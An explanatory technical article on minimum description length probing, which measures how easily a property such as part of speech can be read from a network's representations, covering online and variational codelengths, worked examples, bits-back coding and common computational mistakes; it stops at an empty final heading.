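# Minimum description length probing: measuring how easily a property can be read from neural representations

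## What a codelength measures and why probe accuracy was not enough

Minimum description length (MDL) probing measures how easily a classifier can read some property of an input, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors inside a neural network. Voita and Titov (2020) introduced it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* to replace the usual score, the classifier's accuracy. The new score is the length, in bits, of a message that would convey all the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. A shorter message means the property is easier to extract.

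### Representations and probes

The standard example is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence its grammatical category. The Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English text, distinguishes 45 categories. A tagger needs context, because "walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk home".

ELMo, a language model from 2018, computes a vector of about a thousand numbers for each word at each of its layers. This vector is the word's representation at that layer, and above the lowest layer it also depends on the surrounding words. ELMo was trained to predict words, without part-of-speech tags. To test whether its vectors encode part of speech anyway, a researcher freezes the network, collects the vectors for a tagged corpus and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict each word's tag from its vector. The simplest probe multiplies the vector by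 a matrix to get 45 scores, one per tag, and converts them into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or two hidden layers before the matrix multiplication.

Suppose the probe tags unseen text with 97% accuracy. That alone doesn't show that the network has learned parts of speech, because the probe also learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled words, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the probe's contribution from the network's.

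### Why accuracy became suspect

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared probes on trained LSTMs, the recurrent type of network that ELMo also uses, with probes on an LSTM whose random weights were never updated. With all the tagged data available, probes on the best trained language model reached 97.0% accuracy. Probes on the untrained network reached about 93.7%, well above the 89.9% from giving every word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network still mixes the identities of neighbouring words into each vector, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which configurations of words go with which tags. They tested this by training classifiers to recover the neighbouring words, and the classifiers did better on the untrained network's vectors than on those of any trained network.

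A year later, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran a complementary check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using a real network and meaningless labels. They drew a random tag for each word type and attached it to every occurrence of that word. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising word types, and it might do the same with real tags. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps the vector for "walk" to "verb" because it has learned that pairing, regardless of the word's role in the sentence. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored almost the same on the real tags (97.2% and 97.3%), but the MLP was far better at memorising the random ones (92.8% against 71.2%).

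Both groups recovered a sensible contrast by limiting the probe's training data or size. When Zhang and Bowman used only 1% of the training sentences, the probe's accuracy fell to 74.5% on the untrained network but stayed at 94.8% on the best language model. Hewitt and Liang reduced the MLP probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10, and it still reached 97.2% on real tags but only 80.6% on random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

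The problem with these remedies is that a person has to choose how to handicap the probe. In a blog post about the method, Voita (2020) asks how anyone would know that a probe tuned to do badly on one control task is still reasonable for other tasks, but offers no answer.

Researchers have continued to raise this concern since ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, repeats the warning that high accuracy may reflect the classifier's capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a variant of the problem in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether patching in a vector from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Vectors from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recovering only the vector's position. To account for this, the researchers trained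 control probes on labels drawn at random for each position.

### Labels as a message

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has their labels y₁, …, yₙ. MDL probing instead measures how many bits Alice must send so that Bob can recover every label without error.

If Alice and Bob have agreed on a probability for each possible label, they can use a code in which a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, a label with probability 1/4 takes two, and a near-certain label takes almost none. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) explains that, by the Kraft inequality, every probability distribution has a lossless code with these lengths. A label's length may not be a whole number of bits, but Alice can encode the whole sequence together, so rounding adds at most one bit to the total.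 In practice, researchers only compute the length, without building the code or sending anything.

A probe outputs exactly the probabilities that such a code requires. If Bob had the trained probe too, the labels would cost

L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. This is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that classifiers ordinarily minimise in training, summed over the data and expressed in bits. Most software reports the loss as an average in natural logarithms, so the conversion is to multiply by n and divide by ln 2, about 0.693. Lowering the loss and shortening the message are the same thing.

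Two codes that ignore the representations serve as baselines. The uniform code treats all K classes as equally likely and costs n log₂ K bits. For the 950,028 words in the Penn Treebank training set and 45 tags, that comes to about 5.2 million bits. The label-frequency code uses the share q(k) of each class k and costs n H(y) bits, where

H(y) = −Σₖ q(k) log₂ q(k)

is the entropy of the labels. It assumes that Bob knows the shares, which are only a few numbers.

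In this example, each of eight words has one of four possible tags. Four of the words are nouns, two are verbs, one is an adjective and one is an adverb. The table compares the two baselines with three imaginary probes that Bob already has.

| Code | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8 × log₂ 4 | 16 |
| Label frequencies | 4×1 + 2×2 + 1×3 + 1×3 | 14 |
| Probe A: probability 0.9 on every correct tag | 8 × 0.152 | 1.2 |
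| Probe B: 0.5 on every correct tag, the rest split evenly | 8 × 1 | 8 |
| Probe C: 0.9 on seven correct tags, 0.01 on the eighth | 7 × 0.152 + 6.64 | 7.7 |

Probes A and B both have perfect accuracy, but their codelengths differ by a factor of more than six. Probe C makes one confident error, which accounts for most of its bits, yet its codelength is still slightly shorter than B's.

### The cost of a probe that Bob does not have

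The last three rows of the table omit the bits needed to get the probe to Bob. Alice trained the probe on labels that Bob doesn't have, so he doesn't have the probe either. If we didn't count those bits, codelength would have the same flaw as accuracy. A large enough probe could memorise any set of labels and assign each one a probability near 1, so the labels would appear to take almost no bits to transmit.

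*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) proves that random labels cannot be transmitted for free. If n labels are drawn independently and uniformly from K classes, then with probability at least 1 − 2^−δ, any given code needs at least n log₂ K − δ − 1 bits to transmit them. For δ = 10, the chance that the code saves more than 11 bits relative to n log₂ K is below one in a thousand. The proof counts messages. There are Kⁿ possible label sequences, and too few short messages to encode more than a small fraction of them. If a probe seems to have compressed random labels, the missing bits are in its weights.

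An MLP probe with 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 45 outputs has about 2.07 million weights. Sending them at 32 bits each would take 66 million bits, nearly thirteen times the uniform code for the entire Penn Treebank training set. Voita and Titov therefore use two shorter codes. With the variational code, Alice transmits each weight only as precisely as the task requires. With the online code, she transmits no weights, because Bob trains an identical probe on the labels he has already received. Both codelengths account for the labels and for the bits needed to learn or transmit the probe.

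The codelength reflects effort through the bits needed to convey the model. Real tags follow patterns that hold across many words. If the representations reflect those patterns, a simple rule covers most of the corpus, and a probe can learn it from few examples. Control labels are assigned to word types at random, so knowing the label of "walk" doesn't help predict the label of "run". Alice therefore has to convey the label of every word type at least once, either in the probe's weights or as labels that Bob cannot yet predict. As a result, the codelengths for real tags and control labels can differ widely even when the probes' final accuracies are close.

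Voita and Titov interpret the earlier remedies as manual ways of accounting for what their codes measure, with shrinking the probe corresponding to the variational code and reducing the training data to the online code. The codelength includes the effort needed to extract the property, whereas researchers previously had to find a probe size or amount of training data that revealed it.

In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) illustrate what a final score misses. One model reaches 90% accuracy after a hundred examples and never improves. Another needs a million examples to reach 90% and levels off at 92%. The second has the higher final accuracy, but the first is preferable for most purposes. Yogatama and colleagues also measured the effect on BERT, another language model of 2018, in a question-answering task. Prior training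 on related labelled tasks raised its F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, only from 86.5 to 87.1, but cut the online codelength from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits. Part of that drop occurred because the extra training had already prepared BERT's output layer, so the first 10,000 examples no longer had to be encoded with the uniform code. That head start is still a real saving in effort, and the F1 score barely reflects it.

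### How much the representations can save

There is a ceiling on what any probe can achieve. Suppose that representations and labels come from a joint distribution q(x, y). Take any code, let L(y | x) be the number of bits it spends on label y given representation x, and define p(y | x) = 2^−L(y | x). By the Kraft inequality these values sum to at most 1 over the possible labels. The expected length then exceeds the conditional entropy H(y | x), the average of −log₂ q(y | x), by

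E[L(y | x)] − H(y | x) = E[log₂ (q(y | x) / p(y | x))] ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over x. It measures how far the code's probabilities are from the true ones and cannot be negative. Subtracting the expected length from the entropy of the labels gives

H(y) − E[L(y | x)] ≤ H(y) − H(y | x) = I(y; x).

The expected saving per label, relative to the label-frequency code, is therefore at most the mutual information I(y; x) between representations and labels.

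In the eight-word example, H(y) is 1.75 bits. If the representation fully determines the tag, the mutual information is also 1.75 bits, and a probe could in principle save all 14 bits. If representations and tags are independent, the mutual information is zero, and no probe can give a shorter code on average than the label-frequency code.

Blier and Ollivier state the limit for savings over the uniform code, which is correct when all classes are equally common. When classes are unequal, part of the saving comes from their frequencies rather than from the representations. For example, compression, defined as the uniform codelength divided by the measured one, would be 16/14, or about 1.14, for eight words whose vectors are pure noise.

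Mutual information does not account for the effort needed to extract a property from a representation. Information counts in full even if a probe would need an enormous network or millions of examples to extract it, so two layers can carry equal information about the tags and still differ widely in codelength. Voita and Titov therefore treat high mutual information as necessary for good compression, but also require that the representation permit a simple probe.

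### Every computed codelength is an upper bound

Ideally, the "minimum" in the method's name would be the length of the shortest computer program that prints the labels when given the representations, but no experiment reaches this ideal. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every data set, and that practical MDL uses restricted description methods whose lengths are computable. Probing restricts the description method to a family of probes, a training procedure and one of the two codes.

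A measured codelength is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to encode the labels, and another probe or code might need far fewer. For example, the uniform code takes 199 kilobits to encode the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Given the images, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code took 22.2 kilobits to encode the same labels, and their best online code took 4.10 kilobits. A short codelength is evidence of regularity, but a long one is weaker evidence of its absence because a poor probe or code can also produce it.

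### Where the idea came from

Jorma Rissanen coined the term "minimum description length" in 1978, in a paper based on two-part codes, which describe a model and then use it to describe the data. In 1984 Rissanen introduced codes that predict each item from the items before it, and Philip Dawid proposed the corresponding "prequential" approach to statistics, which is why the online code is also called the prequential code. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp applied the principle to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. Their sender knows the inputs and outputs, their receiver knows only the inputs, and they reduced the number of bits needed to send the weights by allowing the weights to be noisy. According to Honkela and Valpola's *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (2004), the coding argument that justifies this shorter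 code goes back to work by Wallace in 1990. In 2018 Blier and Ollivier restated the problem with Alice as the sender and Bob as the receiver, and found that deep networks compress labels well, especially with the online code. Yogatama and colleagues then used online codelength to measure how quickly pretrained language models learn a new task. Voita and Titov kept the setting but replaced the inputs with frozen representations, so that the codelength became a measurement of the representations.

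## Computing the online codelength

With the online code, Alice does not need to send the probe's weights, because Bob trains the same probe on the labels he already has. To compute the codelength, a researcher trains a probe on the first part of the data, records its loss on the next part, and repeats both steps with more training data.

### The procedure

1. Shuffle the labelled examples once, and use the same order for every representation in the comparison.
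2. Fix everything that determines the trained probe: its architecture, initial weights, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, stopping rule and random seed.
3. Choose block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n.
4. Count log₂ K bits for each of the first t₁ labels, because Bob has nothing to train on yet.
5. Train a probe on the first t₁ examples. With that probe, add up −log₂ p(correct label) over examples t₁ + 1 to t₂.
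6. Return to the initial weights, train on the first t₂ examples, score the next block, and continue to the end.

The total, as Voita and Titov define it, is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θᵢ).

Here i runs from 1 to S − 1, θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ examples, and j runs over the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. The block-wise code comes from Blier and Ollivier. Their pseudocode is correct, but their printed formula starts the sum one block too early and so counts nearly all of the first block twice.

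Step 2 matters because Bob must end up with exactly the same probe as Alice. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, so Blier and Ollivier have the two agree on a random seed. Alice can also send the hyperparameters first, which adds only a few numbers to the message. In principle the recipe also has a length, and *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a full description of the data has to include the learning algorithm. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) adds that this length grows when someone builds specific facts about the dataset into the recipe, and that it should be counted when comparing very different kinds of learning. When researchers use the same probe and recipe on two layers of one network, the recipe adds the same constant to both codelengths, so they can leave it out.

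### Where to put the boundaries

Voita and Titov place the first boundary at 0.1% of the data and double it five times, to 3.2%. The next boundary is at 6.25%, and four more doublings bring it to 100%. On the Penn Treebank training set, the first block has 950 labels and takes about 5,200 bits to encode. A separate probe encodes each of the other ten blocks. The ten probes' training sets add up to almost exactly the size of the full dataset, so one epoch for all ten takes about as much computation as one epoch for an ordinary probe.

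The blocks roughly double in size because probes improve fastest at the start. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use the same schedule for whole image classifiers in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They explain that loss tends to change with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so short early blocks and long later ones keep the estimation error small.

On this schedule, the last block holds half of all the labels, and a single probe trained on the other half encodes it. That probe's average loss has a weight of one half in the codelength per label, while the loss of the probe trained on the first 950 labels has a weight of one thousandth. A representation that helps only with the first few hundred labels will therefore barely shorten the total. Random variation in the last probe's training also affects the codelength of half the labels. The probe that an accuracy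 study would report is trained on all the data, so it has no labels left to encode and doesn't contribute to the codelength.

Other schedules leave different shares of the labels for the last block. On MNIST, Blier and Ollivier repeatedly doubled the block boundary from 8 to 32,768, which left 45% of the 60,000 labels for the last block. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they doubled it from 10 to 40,960, which left only 18%. Codelengths are comparable only if they are computed with the same boundaries.

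The first block also limits the compression that any representation can reach. Even if encoding every later label took zero bits, the first block would still take t₁ log₂ K bits, so compression cannot exceed n/t₁. With Voita and Titov's boundaries, this limit is 1,000, far above any value they measured.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 labels in four classes, so the uniform code takes 2,000 bits. The block boundaries are at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000, and we train the same kind of probe on two representations, A and B.

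| Labels | Probe's training data | A: bits per label | A: bits | B: bits per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none (uniform code) | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 401–1,000 | first 400 | 0.3 | 180 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Total | | | 580 | | 800 |

Compression is 2,000/580, or about 3.4, for A and 2,000/800, or 2.5, for B. A researcher who trained on 400 examples and tested on the other 600 would find the same loss for both. The 220-bit difference comes entirely from labels 101 to 400. After training on 100 or 200 examples, the probe on A predicts these labels well, but the probe on B does not.

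### Splitting the total into data and model cost

To estimate the model cost, a researcher trains one more probe on all n examples and subtracts its loss on those examples, in bits, from the online codelength. That loss is the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob already had the final probe. Blier and Ollivier interpret the difference as the information about the labels that the trained weights contain, and Voita and Titov call it the cost of the model. If the final probe's loss is 250 bits for both representations in the example, the model costs are 580 − 250 = 330 bits for A and 800 − 250 = 550 bits for B.

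The loss-data curve plots the probe's loss per label on examples it has not yet seen against the number of labels it has trained on. If Alice and Bob retrained after every label, the codelength would be the area under this curve. When they encode in blocks, the codelength is the area under a staircase, where each step is as wide as its block and as high as the block's average loss. The staircase usually lies a little above the curve, because a probe that retrained in the middle of a block would predict the rest of it better.

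A horizontal line at 0.25 bits, the final probe's loss per label, cuts the area in two. The part below the line is the 250 bits of data cost. The part above it is the model cost:

A: 100 × 1.75 + 100 × 0.75 + 200 × 0.25 + 600 × 0.05 = 330

B: 100 × 1.75 + 100 × 1.55 + 200 × 0.95 + 600 × 0.05 = 550

A probe that learns from fewer examples reaches the line sooner and leaves less area above it. A weakness of the split is that moving the first boundary can change the model cost considerably. The first block contributes 175 bits to both model costs, more than half of A's, although no probe was used to encode it.

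*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the model cost the regret of the code. It describes reading this quantity as a model's length as heuristic, since every bit that Alice sends encodes a label and none encodes a weight. The paper then proves a version of this reading for a final model that fits its training labels almost perfectly. In that case, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, for a code based on how often the training procedure produces those weights. The theorem does not cover a probe that still needs 0.25 bits per label, because that is not close to a perfect fit. For such a probe, the model cost is the number of extra bits that Alice sent while the probe was still learning.

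The result also depends on which loss the researcher subtracts. Suppose all 1,000 labels are random and a large probe memorises them. The online codelength will be at least about 2,000 bits, and the final probe's loss on its own training labels will be near zero, so subtracting that loss attributes nearly all the bits to the model. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead subtract n times the loss on held-out examples to get the excess description length (EDL), which is close to zero for random labels. Subtracting the training loss counts everything the probe learned, including memorised labels, whereas EDL counts only what helps with new examples. A write-up should state which loss was subtracted.

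### Updating one probe instead of training ten

Another option is to keep one probe and update it as labels arrive, instead of retraining at each boundary. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) developed this approach for image classifiers in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*. When a new batch arrives, they add its loss to the running total before training on it. They then take further training steps on examples from earlier in the sequence, which is called replay. Bob already has the labels for the replayed examples, so he can take the same steps.

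For datasets too large for memory, Bornschein and colleagues keep several pointers into the stored sequence. Each pointer reads forward in the original order, and at step t it jumps back to the beginning with probability 1/t, which makes all earlier examples about equally likely to be read. To score a new batch, they use a moving average of the network's recent weights instead of the latest weights.

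The method yields a loss for every batch instead of ten widely spaced points, so the loss is no longer approximated in coarse steps. It also makes better use of computation. Bornschein and colleagues tried up to 250 random settings per method, and replay gave the shortest codelengths over a wide range of computing budgets. Retraining from scratch gave shorter codelengths only on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and only at the largest budgets. They suspect this is because a network that continues training from earlier weights is known to generalise less well than one trained afresh on the same data.

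On CIFAR-10, their best codelength was 22.1 thousand nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 31.4 thousand for Blier and Ollivier's block-wise code. Replay alone does not explain this improvement. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, replay gave a codelength of 32.4 thousand nats without three additional techniques and 23.3 thousand with them. Most of that reduction came from weight standardisation, a change to the network's convolutional layers that has no counterpart in a linear probe.

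Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, applied replay to probes on frozen image encoders. They ran several probes side by side and adjusted the weight of each one's predictions after every label, which requires a fresh prediction at every step. The case for replay is weaker for a single small probe on stored representations, because ten training runs from scratch take little compute and replay adds settings to choose, such as the number of replay steps. The case is stronger when every run trains a whole network. Marty and colleagues restricted their study to small networks and simple images because the block-wise method required so much compute. They also averaged ten runs at each training size up to 500 examples, and three at each larger size, because results vary most when there is little data.

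### Mistakes that change the number

The most damaging mistake is to score a block after training on it. Bob could not decode such a message, since he would need the block's labels to build the probe that decodes them. Any labels the probe has memorised would then add almost nothing to the codelength. In a training loop that updates continually, the loss added to the total must be computed with the weights from before the update. Donoway and colleagues define the calculation this way for batches, computing the loss for every example in a batch with the weights from before training on that batch.

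Early blocks often lack some of the classes. Voita and Titov's smallest dataset, for classifying the relation between two phrases, has 6,851 training labels in 19 classes, so a first block of 0.1% contains about seven labels. Blier and Ollivier's first block on MNIST had eight labels for ten digits. Training on such a block pushes the probability of an absent class towards zero. If it falls to one in ten thousand, the first example of that class adds 13.3 bits to the codelength, and if it reaches zero, the codelength is infinite. Software that creates outputs only for the classes it finds in the training data cannot assign a probability to an absent class.

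The output layer should therefore include every class from the start. Yang and colleagues mention adding a small pseudo-count to each class before any data arrive. Mixing a neural probe's probabilities with the uniform distribution is a similar safeguard. If the uniform distribution has a weight of 1% in a 19-class task, encoding a label takes at most log₂(19/0.01), or 10.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.015 bits per label.

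Overconfidence causes a similar loss even when all classes are present. A correct label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.001 takes about 10 bits to encode, five times the 2 bits it would take under a uniform code with four classes. Probes trained on little data are especially prone to this, and their first blocks can need more bits than the uniform code. Bornschein and colleagues correct it with a temperature, a positive number that multiplies all the probe's scores before they become probabilities. It makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing which label is most likely, so accuracy does not reveal the problem. When they retrain from scratch, they set aside 10% of the labels already sent and fit the temperature on those. With continual updates, they adjust it on each new batch after scoring the batch and before training on it. The second method shortened the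 codelengths by about 2 to 3% on three image datasets.

Mixing units also causes errors, because some papers report codelengths in nats and others in bits. Blier and Ollivier give their CIFAR-10 result as 45.3 kilobits, and Bornschein and colleagues list the same result in nats, as 31.4 thousand. Dividing the uniform codelength of 166 kilobits by 31.4 would give a compression of 5.3 instead of the correct 3.7. The size of a kilobit also varies between papers. Blier and Ollivier use 1,000 bits. Voita and Titov report 96 kilobits and a compression of 53.06 for ELMo's first layer, which agree only if a kilobit is 1,024 bits.

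Weighting all blocks equally is also a mistake, because they differ in length. In the example, the block losses for representation A are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 bits per label. Multiplying their plain mean by 1,000 labels gives 950 bits instead of 580. The correct codelength is the sum of each block's mean loss multiplied by its length.

### Early stopping on labels that Bob does not have

Voita and Titov's standard training recipe uses a separate development set of 40,117 labelled words. They halve the learning rate after any epoch that does not reach a new lowest loss on this set, and they stop training after four such epochs in a row. Bob needs the development labels to make the same decisions and arrive at the same probe, but the online codelength does not include the bits for sending them. Sending them with the uniform code would take about 220,000 bits, more than twice the codelength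 that Voita and Titov report for ELMo's first layer.

Bob can follow this rule without the labels if Alice sends him one bit per epoch to indicate whether the loss reached a new low. If each of the ten probes trained for 50 epochs, that would come to 500 bits, or about 0.5% of the first layer's codelength, so leaving them out makes little difference. On the relation dataset, where the online codelength for the same layer is only 8.8 kilobits, the same 500 bits would add more than 5%.

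Choosing the training time for each block can shorten the code considerably. Blier and Ollivier tested a code in which Alice looks at the next block, picks the number of training epochs that encodes it best, and sends that number with the block. There were at most ten epochs to choose from, so each choice added only a few bits. The codelength on CIFAR-10 still fell from 45.3 to 34.9 kilobits, mainly because the network no longer overfitted the early blocks. A development set can help in the same way. When 40,117 extra labels are used to decide how long to train a probe on 950 labels, the early part of the loss-data curve shows what is possible with better information about when to stop than the 950 labels alone could provide.

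A researcher who wants the curve to reflect only the labels already sent can take the development set from those labels, which leaves slightly fewer for training each probe. A fixed number of epochs also works if the researcher chooses it before seeing the results. If the researcher keeps the separate development set, the total codelength should include Alice's one bit per epoch.

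## Computing the variational codelength

With the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights to Bob and then uses the probe to encode the labels. The hard part is sending the weights in few enough bits, since a probe can easily have more weights than there are labels.

### Why sending the weights outright fails

The simplest scheme is a two-part code. Alice trains a probe, sends its weights θ, and then sends the labels:

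L = L_param(θ) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ).

L_param(θ) is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. At 32 bits each, a million weights take 32 megabits, about 200 times the uniform code for the CIFAR-10 labels. Pruning and coarser rounding reduce this number, but not enough to bring it below the uniform code. Using published results for heavily compressed image networks, Blier and Ollivier found that the weights alone needed more than 400 kilobits on MNIST, over twice the uniform code for the labels.

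Alice can do better if she and Bob agree on a prior, a probability distribution α over weights. She rounds each weight θ to a grid with spacing ε and encodes it in −log₂(α(θ)ε) bits. Halving the spacing adds one bit per weight, while a coarser grid makes the probe's predictions worse. The best spacing also differs between weights, because some can change a lot without affecting any prediction. With the variational code, training also sets a suitable precision for each weight.

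### A distribution for every weight

Alice and Bob again agree on a prior α before Alice looks at the labels. Instead of a single value for each weight, Alice learns a distribution β, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation for each weight. The codelength is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E[−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)],

where the expectation is over weights θ drawn from β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the learned distribution to the prior, is the model cost. The second is the average cost of the labels.

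For one weight with prior N(0, 1) and learned distribution N(μ, σ²), the model cost in bits is

(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / (2 ln 2).

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the codelength for the weights comes from specifying them precisely. A weight that must lie within about 0.1 of its mean takes 2.6 bits even when that mean is zero, and halving a small standard deviation adds about one more bit. A weight whose distribution equals the prior takes no bits, because Alice has learned nothing about it to send to Bob.

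The scale of the prior also affects the codelength. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1, the weight in the first row would take about 290 bits to encode. Blier and Ollivier used 0.05 for their image networks because it gave the shortest codelengths. If Alice picks the best of eight candidate scales, she needs only three more bits to tell Bob which one she chose.

### How Bob gives bits back

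Alice has to send a specific value for each weight, and a value to three decimal places takes more than the 3.3 bits given by the KL divergence. The bits-back argument explains why the codelength still counts only those 3.3 bits. It assumes that Alice also has an unrelated message for Bob, already compressed so that its bits look random.

1. Alice trains on the labels with a deterministic procedure and obtains β.
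2. She draws a set of weights from β, using bits of the unrelated message in place of coin tosses.
3. She sends those weights, encoded with the prior.
4. She sends the labels, encoded with the probe that has those weights.
5. Bob decodes the weights and then the labels. He now has everything that Alice trained on, so he repeats her training and obtains β as well.
6. From β and the weights, Bob works out which bits Alice used to make the draw. He has received that part of the unrelated message for free.

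If Alice rounds the weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 to the nearest thousandth, sending it with the prior takes 12.0 bits on average. Bob recovers 8.7 bits of the other message, so the net length is 3.3 bits. A grid ten times finer adds 3.3 bits to both the amount sent and the amount recovered. The net length stays the same, so the grid spacing does not appear in the formula.

*Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) notes that the scheme is often impractical in real settings. *Variational Hyper-Encoding Networks* (2020) describes how the scheme also needs a sender with spare bits to transmit. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) points out that Bob can recover β only if Alice sends the labels along with the weights, so the argument does not directly help someone who wants to store a small network without its training data.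 These objections do not affect probing, because Alice sends the labels and researchers only compute the length.

Havasi and colleagues also propose a code that works without the unrelated message. Alice and Bob use a shared random seed to draw the same list of candidate weights from the prior, and Alice sends the index of a candidate that suits β. If the index is 3.3 bits long, the list has about ten entries. Each additional bit doubles the list, so drawing it for a whole probe at once is infeasible, but the scheme lets us interpret the KL divergence as the length of an index.

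### What training minimises

Variational inference methods approximate the posterior, the distribution over weights that follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. They do this by maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The variational codelength is the negative ELBO, converted to bits, so training a variational probe minimises the codelength directly. Voita and Titov point out that any variational method could in principle be used to compute it.

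The name "lower bound" refers to an exact quantity that is usually too hard to compute. Averaging the probability of all the labels over the prior gives

p_Bayes(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) α(θ) dθ,

and the exact Bayesian codelength is L_Bayes = −log₂ p_Bayes(y | x). By Bayes' rule, the posterior is p(θ | x, y) = p(y | x, θ) α(θ) / p_Bayes(y | x). Substituting this into the variational codelength gives

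L_var = L_Bayes + KL(β ‖ p(θ | x, y)).

Blier and Ollivier print the two distributions in the last term in the reverse order, but the derivation gives the order shown here. The term is never negative, and it is zero only when β equals the posterior. A variational codelength may therefore be long because the labels need many bits even with the exact posterior, or because β approximates the posterior poorly, and the total alone is not enough to tell which. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) builds a Bayesian framework for probing around the exact Bayesian codelength.

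### Bayesian compression

Voita and Titov used a variational method that removes whole neurons during training, taken from *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (Louizos, Ullrich and Welling, 2017). In the blog post about MDL probing, Voita writes that this makes the method attractive because researchers can inspect the remaining probe as well as its codelength.

The method gives each neuron a scale z, which all its outgoing weights share. Given the scale, each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation |z|. The scale has its own prior, which favours values near zero but also allows large ones. Louizos and colleagues tried two such priors, a log-uniform prior with density proportional to 1/|z| and a half-Cauchy prior with a peak at zero and a long tail.

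With the log-uniform prior, the learned distribution for each scale is a Gaussian with mean μ_z and variance σ_z². If the variance is much larger than the squared mean, the neuron's output is mostly noise, and later layers learn to ignore it. After training, the researcher removes every neuron for which log(σ_z²/μ_z²) exceeds a threshold. Louizos and colleagues chose the threshold by eye, because the neurons usually fell into two well-separated groups. On a fully connected MNIST network, pruning with the log-uniform prior reduced the inputs from 784 to 278 and the two hidden layers from 300 and 100 neurons to 98 and 13, while the error rose only from 1.6% to 1.8%.

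Once the scale is factored out, the N(0, 1) formula above gives each weight's codelength exactly. The distribution over a removed neuron's weights can return to the prior, so those weights add nothing to the total codelength. Each scale also adds to the total, but adds less as it becomes noisier.

Louizos and colleagues report compression rates of up to several hundred, which measure how much less storage a network needs after pruning and rounding. These rates are not comparable with compression in MDL probing. Havasi and colleagues observe that this method ends with one fixed set of weights and does not try to reach the codelength given by the KL divergence.

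### A prior that is not a distribution

The log-uniform prior does not define a code because its total probability is infinite. This matters more for measuring codelength than for shrinking networks. *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017) describes the KL divergence from a Gaussian to this prior as containing an infinite constant, although the rest is still meaningful. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, go further and conclude that the usual MDL argument cannot explain the sparsity that the prior produces, and that the training objective is better seen as ordinary fitting with a penalty.

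Software drops the constant and counts a completely noisy scale as zero bits. By a rough calculation, the dropped constant is about 5.5 bits per scale if the prior covers only the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers. That adds up to about 17 kilobits for the 3,024 inputs and hidden neurons of the MLP probe, roughly a sixth of the online codelength for ELMo's first layer. Hron and colleagues warn that the choice of range is itself an assumption.

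The constant cancels when a researcher subtracts the codelengths of two representations measured with the same probe, but not in compression, which is a ratio, or in a comparison with the online code. The half-Cauchy prior avoids the problem because its total probability is one. A write-up should name the prior it used, since the problem depends on that choice.

### Training the probe and reading off the number

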